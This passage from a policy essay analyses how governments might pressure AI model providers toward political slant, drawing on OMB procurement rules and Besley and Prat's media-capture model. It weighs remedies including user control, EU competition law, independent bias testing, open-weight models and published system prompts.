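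Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) covered the rules in an acquisition letter that May. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

There is a reasonable case for such rules, because officials use these models for public work and citizens of every political view pay for them. A large buyer can also demand to see a system prompt, which a single subscriber can't. Under the rules, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, so a company can comply without revealing its most valuable secrets.

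Critics doubt that the rules will reveal much. Hickok (2026) objected that they let vendors evaluate themselves and apply only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. A more basic objection is that the government has political interests. The executive order is called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and all the examples of ideological bias that Brookings picked out from it are ideas associated with the left. A later administration could keep the same rules and use examples associated with the right.

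### Why many providers are harder to capture than a few

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, explain how competition can protect the news from a government. In their model, several outlets learn something damaging about the politician in power, who can offer each of them a reward for keeping quiet. Outlets can't invent news, and people prefer outlets that have some. The politician succeeds in silencing them all if

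n × τ × a ≤ r

Here n is the number of outlets, a is what an outlet would earn if it alone published the story, r is the value of staying in power, and τ is what it costs the politician to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit.

Each outlet has to receive the full a, because an outlet that refused while the others stayed silent would be the only one with the story. Suppose a is 10, τ is 1.5 and r is 50. Silencing three outlets costs 45, so the politician pays. Silencing four costs 60, which is more than r, so the politician doesn't pay and voters learn the truth. If outlets accepted only what they would have earned had they all published, the total would be 15 however many there were, and having more outlets would not protect voters.

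A low τ makes capture cheaper. It tends to be low when an outlet's owner has other businesses that the government can help. Until 2003, for example, the group that made Fiat cars controlled two of Italy's three largest national newspapers, and it could gain from limits on car imports or subsidies for new cars. Most of the companies behind the leading assistants also have other businesses that the government can help, including advertising, cloud computing and rockets.

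Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude. It doesn't show that concentrated ownership kept leaders in power, because leaders who stay for a long time may themselves concentrate ownership.

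A purchasing standard can undo the protection that comes from having several providers. The government needs AI services anyway, so it can attach one condition to all its contracts instead of paying for each provider's cooperation separately. Suppose it spends 60 a year, divided equally among the providers that comply, and a provider that refused would gain 10 from users who valued its independence. With three providers, each contract is worth 20, so all three comply. With ten, each contract is worth only 6, so a provider would earn more by refusing.

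Having more providers therefore still helps, but only if users can recognise and reward a provider that refuses to comply. If they can't tell its answers from anyone else's, it gains nothing by refusing, and every provider complies however many there are. The model is about hiding bad news, which OMB's rules don't require, but a government could enforce the word "neutral" in a way that suited it. Providers can limit the effect on the public by selling agencies a separate version with its own instructions, but using one AI model for everybody is cheaper.

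### Giving users more control

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* warns that officials could use rules about content to make companies promote a political agenda. It proposes combining competition with user control. It argues that more competitors alone won't give users the accuracy they expect, because companies compete for attention. Users should also have a say in how companies collect data and train and evaluate models, and should be able to set some of the terms on which an assistant answers them.

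People may use this control to get more of what they already believe. A setting for political outlook would free them from the owner's slant but could sort them by party within a single product. Controls over which sources an assistant searches pose some of the same risk. Giving users a say in training avoids this risk only if users with different politics have to agree, and the proposal doesn't specify who would represent them or whether a company could overrule them.

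Its plans for regulators are more concrete. Assistants would come under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. That could spare regulators from fighting each bundle separately. In the WhatsApp case, rivals spent almost five months either banned or facing a prohibitive fee before the EU's order. Vetted researchers would also get access to models to test them for bias, and authorities could order design changes after user complaints. Outside testing seems the most useful of these ideas against owner-imposed slant, because it doesn't depend on users noticing the slant.

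Choice screens would probably achieve less than their supporters hope. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, hardly any Google users switched to Bing when asked to choose, but many kept it after trying it. If people choose assistants the same way, a list of names would change few people's choices, and a trial period would change more. People also wouldn't learn about slant from a choice screen unless it showed the results of independent tests.

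Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because their maker can't quietly change a copy that is already on someone else's computer. Open-weight models also make it cheaper to launch a new assistant, and in Besley and Prat's model lower entry costs make capture harder. But any slant from training remains in each copy, so apps with different owners may share a slant if they are built on the same model. Whoever runs a copy can also add new instructions that slant its answers.

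Publishing an assistant's instructions would make sudden edits easier to spot, if someone checks them. A company may publish incomplete instructions, as happened with Grok, but an auditor with access to the live system could compare the published version with the one in use. Publication would be more useful if each answer also named the model that produced it, so a Grok Bot user could see when Claude was answering.
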